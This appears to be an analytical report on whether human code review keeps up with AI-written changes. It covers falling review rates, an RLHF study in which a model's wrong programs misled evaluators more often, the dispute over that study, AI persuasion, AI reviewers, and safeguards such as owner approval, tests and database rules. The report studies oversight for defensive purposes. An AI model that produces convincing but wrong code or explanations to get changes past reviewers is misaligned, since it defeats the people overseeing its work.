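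Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, far more than an ordinary contributor would. Humans reviewed about 50% of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but that share later fell below 30%, or to about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. If the share reviewed falls fastest where the number of changes grows fastest, an average across all contributors will understate the problem.

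Other studies of open-source projects describe review in a single period rather than how it changes over time, and their results don't all agree. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI help had no review or comment from anyone else. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than human-written ones, though projects merged them faster.

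### Whether wrong code has become more convincing

More capable models could also lower h if their mistakes look more convincing. Developers often train language models on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model trained this way might learn to produce work that is right, or work that only looks right to the people judging it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used programming problems and questions about long texts to test whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to mislead people. For the programming part, ten students with Python experience judged programs written by a small model before and after RLHF. The students had ten minutes per program, could run it and write their own tests, and did not know which version of the model had written it.

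As a stand-in for human approval, the researchers rewarded the model during training whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, out of an average of 34. They chose this because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests per program.

After the training, the model solved barely more problems, but evaluators approved its programs more often. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, and their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. They spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the extra errors did not come from reduced effort.

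The evaluators also seem to have become worse at telling good programs from bad ones, not just more lenient. Approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and errors by 14.4, so nearly all the additional approvals apparently went to wrong programs. If the evaluators had only become more lenient, they would have approved more correct programs too, and errors would have risen by less than approvals.

Wrong programs from the trained model often passed every test an evaluator wrote. They also had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators found them harder to read and relied more on testing. A reviewer who trusts CI because the code is hard to follow faces much the same risk. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests, its wrong programs misled people far less often.

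If h fell by the same proportion in the running example, it would drop from 0.5 to 0.37, and missed weakenings would rise from six to about seven. With twice the volume and r at 0.4, the number missed would rise from 16 to about 17. Convincing mistakes matter less when most changes go unread, because they can only mislead reviewers who read the code.

### The dispute over that experiment

These results do not describe current systems. The programming model had seven billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, and the reward was much cruder than one a developer would use now. People also dispute whether the training was realistic even for its time.

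Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment. Their main criticism is that the training software cut the long texts so short that more than 85% of the questions about them could not be answered from what remained, so the model could learn little except how to sound right. When they repeated one version of the training with the full texts and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards by giving worse answers.

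The programming experiment had a milder version of this problem. The software cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited the length of the model's answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics write in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the programming result. The original researchers replied there that such cuts are common in training software, and they stand by their claim that the effect was unintended.

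Nobody involved in the dispute repeated the human evaluations. The critics challenge the idea that ordinary training produces misleading models, but not the finding that these ten evaluators missed more errors after the model received this particular training. The finding remains a single small result, with a p-value of 0.049 for the programming evaluators.

### Persuasion in conversation

In more recent experiments on political opinions and charitable giving, researchers from the University of Oxford and AISI compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale more than elite debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

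Much of this advantage seems to come from writing more. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers made an AI system write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. Listeners were also bad at noticing false claims, and their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many claims were wrong.

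A reviewer who asks why the ownership check is gone could likewise get an instant reply with a dozen reasons, each of which takes time to verify. All of them could be true without mentioning the phone app. AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 in the follow-up five to ten months later, but a reviewer would only have to stay convinced until they approved the merge.

Still, this is indirect evidence about code review. A reviewer can check an explanation by searching for other callers of a function or trying a request that should be blocked, whereas a voter can't run a test on an argument about immigration. The study also compares AI with people, not newer models with older ones, so it doesn't show that newer models' explanations are harder for reviewers to resist.

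### Fewer elementary mistakes

Better models could make the reviewer's job easier by lowering w. Theori, which sells security testing, had five models from Anthropic and OpenAI build 28 applications, then scanned them with its own product. According to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, the scans produced 8,827 detections. Theori removed duplicates and tried to exploit the rest, which left 434 confirmed problems.

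The testers had expected SQL injection and cross-site scripting everywhere but found very little of either. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, said current models understand well-documented flaws better, and that these flaws take less context to find and fix. SQL injection was also somewhat rarer with AI help in the Gemini experiment.

By contrast, access control flaws, which let users reach data beyond their permissions, like the one in the invoice application, made up 11% of findings in the small applications and 28% in a large website system that the models had rewritten. An agent can easily add an ownership check to one function. But in an application with hundreds of routes to its data, it has to apply the same rule to every route, and Theori found that it missed a few.

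These percentages are shares of the problems found, so the 28% could partly reflect fewer problems of other kinds. The figure also comes from one large application, and the company profits from finding flaws. Like most evidence in this area, the test concerns checks that an agent never added rather than checks it removed.

If the pattern holds more widely, the flaws that remain will often be hard to see in a diff. A reviewer can see an unsafe database query in the changed line, but has to know about the other routes to see that one lacks a check. The most common problem in Theori's test, at 21% of findings, was code that lets a user exhaust the system's resources. To spot it, a reviewer has to know how many requests the system should handle, and that number often isn't in the code.

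Some of the remaining flaws are easy to see, though. Almost half of the critical findings were exposed secrets, such as passwords and keys written directly into the code. Anyone who reads the diff can see these, so more reading would still catch some serious problems.

### How a falling hit rate can be good news

If newer models mainly stop making mistakes that are easy to spot, reviewers will block a smaller share of the weakened changes they read, even if they are as careful as ever. Suppose that five of the ten weakened changes in the running example are easy to spot and five are hard, and that reviewers block 80% of the easy ones they read and 20% of the hard ones. They block half of those they read overall, and six of the ten get through because some go unread. A better model then avoids four of the easy ones. Reviewers now block only 30% of the weakened changes they read, but about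 4.6 get through instead of six.

Theori's results suggest that something like this may be happening, but they don't show how far w has fallen, if at all. In this example, w fell by 40%, from 1% to 0.6%. If volume doubles and reading time stays fixed, that fall is too small to offset the increase, even without counting the lower hit rate.

The same effect makes it hard to measure whether reviewers are keeping up. If reviewers in a study caught a smaller share of a newer model's natural mistakes than of an older model's, the newer model's mistakes might be better disguised, or it might no longer make the easy ones. To tell which, researchers would also need to show reviewers the same weakened changes with descriptions written by each model.

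### Which terms have been measured over time

No published study seems to have tracked in either way how often people catch successive models' mistakes. The evidence for the four terms is very uneven.

| Term | Evidence over time | Still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| V: changes submitted | Measured at one company, where it grew 3.1 times | How typical that company is |
| r: share really read | Recorded human review fell from 89% to 68% at that company, but held at about 80% for changes with no detected AI use in open-source AI projects | Whether people read what they approved |
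| h: chance of blocking | One experiment before and after training a small model, on wrong programs | Any trend for weakened safeguards or current models |
| w: share that weaken a safeguard | None | Whether newer models weaken fewer safeguards than older ones |

The company records don't provide the missing evidence on h or w, even though several new Claude models came out during the period they cover. He and colleagues tried to estimate how much three of these releases had raised developers' output. As a check, they added an invented release in August 2025, when none of the three came out, and the invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Developers were using AI more every month, so the researchers could not separate the effect of better models from that of heavier use. A company that wanted to know whether newer models had changed its reviewers' hit rate would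 have the same difficulty, unless it planted known weakenings and counted how many its reviewers blocked.

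## Which measures help reviewers catch weakened safeguards

Planting known weakenings in code under review would also show whether a measure works, but no published study seems to have done this with deleted safeguards. Existing tests used other kinds of fault, and some proposed measures have never been tested for their effect on detection. Among the measures with a clear effect on reviewers, the brief security instruction in *Less is More* still takes the least effort. Adding a checklist to that instruction brought no measurable improvement, and labels that mark code as AI-written have not clearly changed reviewers' decisions.

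### Splitting a change into coherent parts

Reviewers can easily overlook a deleted check in the middle of a long restructuring, which is one reason to ask authors to separate unrelated edits. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase and colleagues (2019) tested this separation with 12 professional developers and 16 postgraduate students. The participants reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a small Java game. The changes combined a new feature with a refactoring and contained three planted defects. Half of the participants received everything in one pull request, and the other half received the feature and the refactoring in separate pull requests.

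| | One combined pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) |
| False reports | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Only the difference in false reports was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and di Biase and colleagues did not correct for running several tests. Splitting the change did not help people find more defects, although a study with 14 people per group could easily miss a moderate benefit. In the group with separate pull requests, 17 of 18 defect reports were correct, compared with 20 of 26 in the other group. Fewer false reports are still useful because code authors find it harder to dismiss a reviewer who is usually right.

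In the running example, the deletion of the ownership check already has its own pull request, so splitting the change would make no difference. If the deletion were buried in a large restructuring, splitting would give the two deleted lines their own pull request and description. The reviewer would be more likely to notice them but would know no more about the phone app.

### A machine critique beside the reviewer

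In 2024, OpenAI tested whether one AI system could help people find another's mistakes (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). It trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write comments on flawed code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and checked that an AI critic missed each bug at least sometimes. Contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed code either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete.

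CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than those without it, and caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT by itself. CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than contractors working alone, and contractors who used its comments fell in between. In one published example, based on the folder task from the experiment by Perry and colleagues, CriticGPT objected to the kind of path check that a participant in that experiment had accepted.

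The code in that study was short, and CriticGPT could not open other files. It could have flagged the missing ownership check, but it could not have found the phone app.

A newer trial was less encouraging. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 72 reviews of small programs by 29 developers. Most of the problems planted in the programs concerned maintainability rather than wrong behaviour. The median review identified 50% of the planted problems, whether the developer started from scratch or from a review by ChatGPT.

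This is a surprisingly poor result for the pairs, because ChatGPT's reviews already listed 42% of the planted problems on average. If reviewers had kept those and searched the rest of the code as well as they did unaided, they should have found roughly 70%. Instead, they concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had commented on. They reported more problems (11.8 on average, against 7.7 without help), but two outside developers rated ChatGPT's additional findings as less severe than the planted ones. Reviewers were no faster or more confident with ChatGPT's help.

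In a third condition, the researchers gave reviewers a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem. Reviewers usually kept the whole list, so they were willing to accept correct comments. But they also kept 89% of the issues in ChatGPT's real reviews, and the study doesn't show how well they would reject an incorrect comment.

In both experiments, a person working with an AI reviewer found about as many planted faults as the better of the two would have found alone, so the results conflict less than they appear to. Adding CriticGPT helped because it found more faults than the contractors did, while the ChatGPT reviews found no more than the developers did. A stronger AI reviewer should therefore increase the number of faults found, but the person may add little if they start from its comments.

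### Deciding before seeing the AI's opinion

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the reviewer has submitted their own. They did not test this order, but there is evidence for the principle outside code. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) studied "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before accepting a recommendation, such as having to decide first. These steps reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than explanations did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, and there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it.

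That trade-off could make the measure hard to introduce, because developers may prefer to see the AI's review first even if it narrows their search. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the company WirelessCar in which developers tried two versions of an AI review tool. They generally preferred the version that presented its review at the start to the one that waited for questions, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the pull request was.

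Deciding before seeing advice doesn't fully protect people either. The pathology experts who estimated tumour cells did this, and they still sometimes gave up a correct estimate for wrong advice.

In code review, the author's description also gives the reviewer an opinion early. A reviewer of the invoice change could read the diff before the description and write down what the deleted lines prevented. Having written "customers downloading each other's invoices", the reviewer would have a reason to check the description's claim that the lines were "redundant". Reading in this order would not tell the reviewer where to look, though, and no experiment seems to have tested it with pull requests.

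### Why machine reviewers do not settle the matter

AI reviewers have improved a great deal since CriticGPT, and they don't get tired. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later found and fixed. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 47.7%.

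People and the best agent together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs, according to the paper, but the researchers calculated that figure without having them work together. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in the test before the merge and missed the other half. The 82.1% is all of the first half plus the 64.2% of the second half that the agent caught. The 50% that the paper gives for people working alone therefore reflects how the researchers assembled the test, not how good reviewers are. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues shows why a real pair could do worse than 82.1%.

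The agents also did badly on problems like the invoice change. The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff. Only 22.8% of the bugs in two large company repositories were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and the agents' performance was up to 25.5% lower on the company repositories. An agent that searches the repository for callers of `download_invoice` would find the phone app if its code is stored there, but not if another team keeps it elsewhere.

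Agents using the leading models opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. The agents mostly read and searched the code, and rarely ran it. In one case, all the models endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what it was supposed to do. A description such as "No change in behaviour" could mislead AI and human reviewers in the same way.

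The test contained no harmless changes, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The best agent reported about six findings per change, and the test checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. The others could be real problems, trivial remarks or mistakes. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) gives some idea of the mix for ChatGPT, which raised only 10% of the points that human reviewers had made about 179 pull requests. About 40% of ChatGPT's additional findings were meaningful, and people would have to read and reject the rest.

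In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five language models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the written requirement. The models often rejected correct solutions, and they made more misjudgements when asked to explain their verdict and propose a fix. Their explanations did not always support the verdict. The solutions were short functions, and some of the models are well behind current ones, so error rates may now be lower. The result is still a reason not to assume that a detailed objection is well founded.

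For the invoice change, an AI reviewer could therefore approve a harmful deletion because the description sounds right, or reject a justified one for a reason that sounds just as convincing. Jin and Chen suggest checking such objections by running tests on both the original code and the model's proposed fix, so that the decision is based on what the code does. This helps only if a test makes the request that the safeguard should refuse.

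AI review has not clearly reduced people's workload. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that after a company introduced an AI reviewer, the number of human comments per pull request did not fall significantly, and pull requests took longer to close. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing real problems.

### Showing reviewers where the risk is

Other proposals would direct reviewers' attention within a large AI-written change. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a review tool designed in workshops with 17 practitioners. Reviewers would start with an overview of the whole change, then read an assessment of each file, and finally review small groups of related edits. The tool would mark risky files and lines, and show a separate AI "judge's" verdicts as traffic lights.

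The researchers then showed a video of a prototype to other practitioners and some of the workshop participants. After discarding 54 survey responses that appeared to come from language models, they had 43 left. Respondents gave the three levels average ratings between 3.50 and 3.91 out of 5, and 63% expected the tool to reduce their review effort. Nobody used the prototype to review code, so the study can't show whether it helps people find problems.

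The tool would rate a line as riskier if developers had rarely changed it, which suits the ownership check fairly well. This would draw attention to the deletion of a check that had gone unchanged for years, but not to the deletion of one added last month. The traffic lights are more doubtful, because a green light on the invoice change would give reviewers another reason to stop looking.

A simpler proposal is to attach a summary of evidence to each pull request. Kamalı and colleagues argue for a workflow in which AI agents add information to the pull request before review and people keep control of the main decisions, but they don't test it. For the invoice change, a useful summary would list every caller a search had found, name the repositories the search covered, and give the result of a test in which one customer requested another's invoice. The reviewer could verify each item quickly,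 and explanations helped in the maze experiments because people could verify them quickly. If the search had not covered the phone app's code, the reviewer could at least see that from the summary.

### Requiring approval from a named owner

GitHub lets a project name owners for particular files and block a merge until one of them approves. If the file with `download_invoice` has a named owner, the change has to go to someone who is responsible for that file and may well know about the phone app.

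Requiring code owners to review changes to listed files guarantees that the right person receives the change, but that person may still miss the problem. For example, an OpenSSL developer favoured the change that made Debian's keys predictable. Owners can also become overloaded if the list includes too many files. No experiment seems to have measured how many more faults owners catch than other reviewers.

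The formula for missed weakenings roughly estimates the possible gain. In the running example, six of ten weakened changes get through. Suppose six of the ten touch listed files, and owners read all six and block 60% of them. Owners would then miss 2.4 changes on average, and ordinary review would miss 2.4 of the other four, so 4.8 would get through instead of six. The improvement is modest because people still have to notice the weakening.

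### Tests that fail when a check disappears

A required test can block the merge even if nobody reads the change. The test for the invoice application needs two customers who are both logged in:

```python
def test_customer_cannot_download_anothers_invoice():
    owner, other = make_customer(), make_customer()
    invoice = make_invoice(owner)
    with pytest.raises(PermissionDenied):
        download_invoice(other, invoice.id)
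```

The second customer differs from the owner in only one respect, so only the ownership check can cause the refusal. A team can confirm that the test works by deleting that check in a trial copy and seeing whether the test fails. In the invented example above, if such tests covered the same six changes and stopped all of them, 2.4 weakenings would get through instead of 4.8.

This test calls the function directly, so it fails even when deleting the check is harmless because every caller also checks the owner. That failure is a false alarm unless the team wants both checks. A test that sends the request through the phone app would fail only if a customer could obtain the file, but someone would have to write one for every route, including the routes that people forget.

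The same pull request might also edit the test, perhaps with the explanation that the test covers "removed logic", and CI would then pass. A reviewer could still notice the edit, but Yang and colleagues cite research in which test code received less discussion in review than other code. Requiring an owner's approval for changes to safeguard test files would help, as would having CI run the previous version of those tests against the new code. A failure would alert reviewers to the change, though they would still have to judge it, since teams sometimes have good reasons to change a safeguard test.

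### Permissions enforced while the program runs

Other safeguards act after the merge, when the system receives a request it should refuse. Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) built one called Granite for GitHub's automated workflows. A workflow consists of jobs, and each job consists of steps, many of which run code from outside the project. GitHub grants permissions to a whole job, so a step that only needs to read files may also be able to change them. Granite keeps the job's real access token away from the steps. A separate controller checks each request against a policy for that step and uses the token only if the policy allows the request.

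Of 12,915 jobs from 500 workflows, 46.3% had more permissions than they needed. In tests on 42 such jobs, Granite stopped all ten kinds of attack that the researchers reproduced. It removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it and added 7.9% to the average step's running time. However, Granite relies on the workflow file and the policy being correct, so a person still has to notice if a pull request widens the permissions in the policy.

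Granite would not help the invoice application, because it protects a project's repository and not the application's data. The equivalent would be a database rule that lets each customer's requests read only that customer's invoices. `load_invoice` would then return nothing for another customer's invoice, so deleting the check in `download_invoice` would not expose any invoices. The rule works only if the application passes the customer's identity to the database, and it covers only files that the database controls.

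The three measures fail in different situations, as the table shows for the invoice application. In this example, the team has listed the existing invoice code and its tests as needing an owner's approval.

| Change | Owner's approval | Test with two customers | Database rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the ownership check | Owner has to notice | Blocks the merge | Refuses the stranger |
| Deletes the check and the test | Owner has to notice | No longer runs | Refuses the stranger |
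| Adds `download_receipt` without a check, in a new file | Not required | Does not cover receipts | Refuses the stranger only if it covers receipts |
| Loosens the database rule itself | Required only if the rule's file is listed | Still passes, because the function's check remains | Gives less protection |

In the last row, every test passes and customers still can't download each other's invoices through this function. But the application has lost one of its two layers of protection, and anyone who later removed the check in `download_invoice` because it looked like a duplicate would remove the other.
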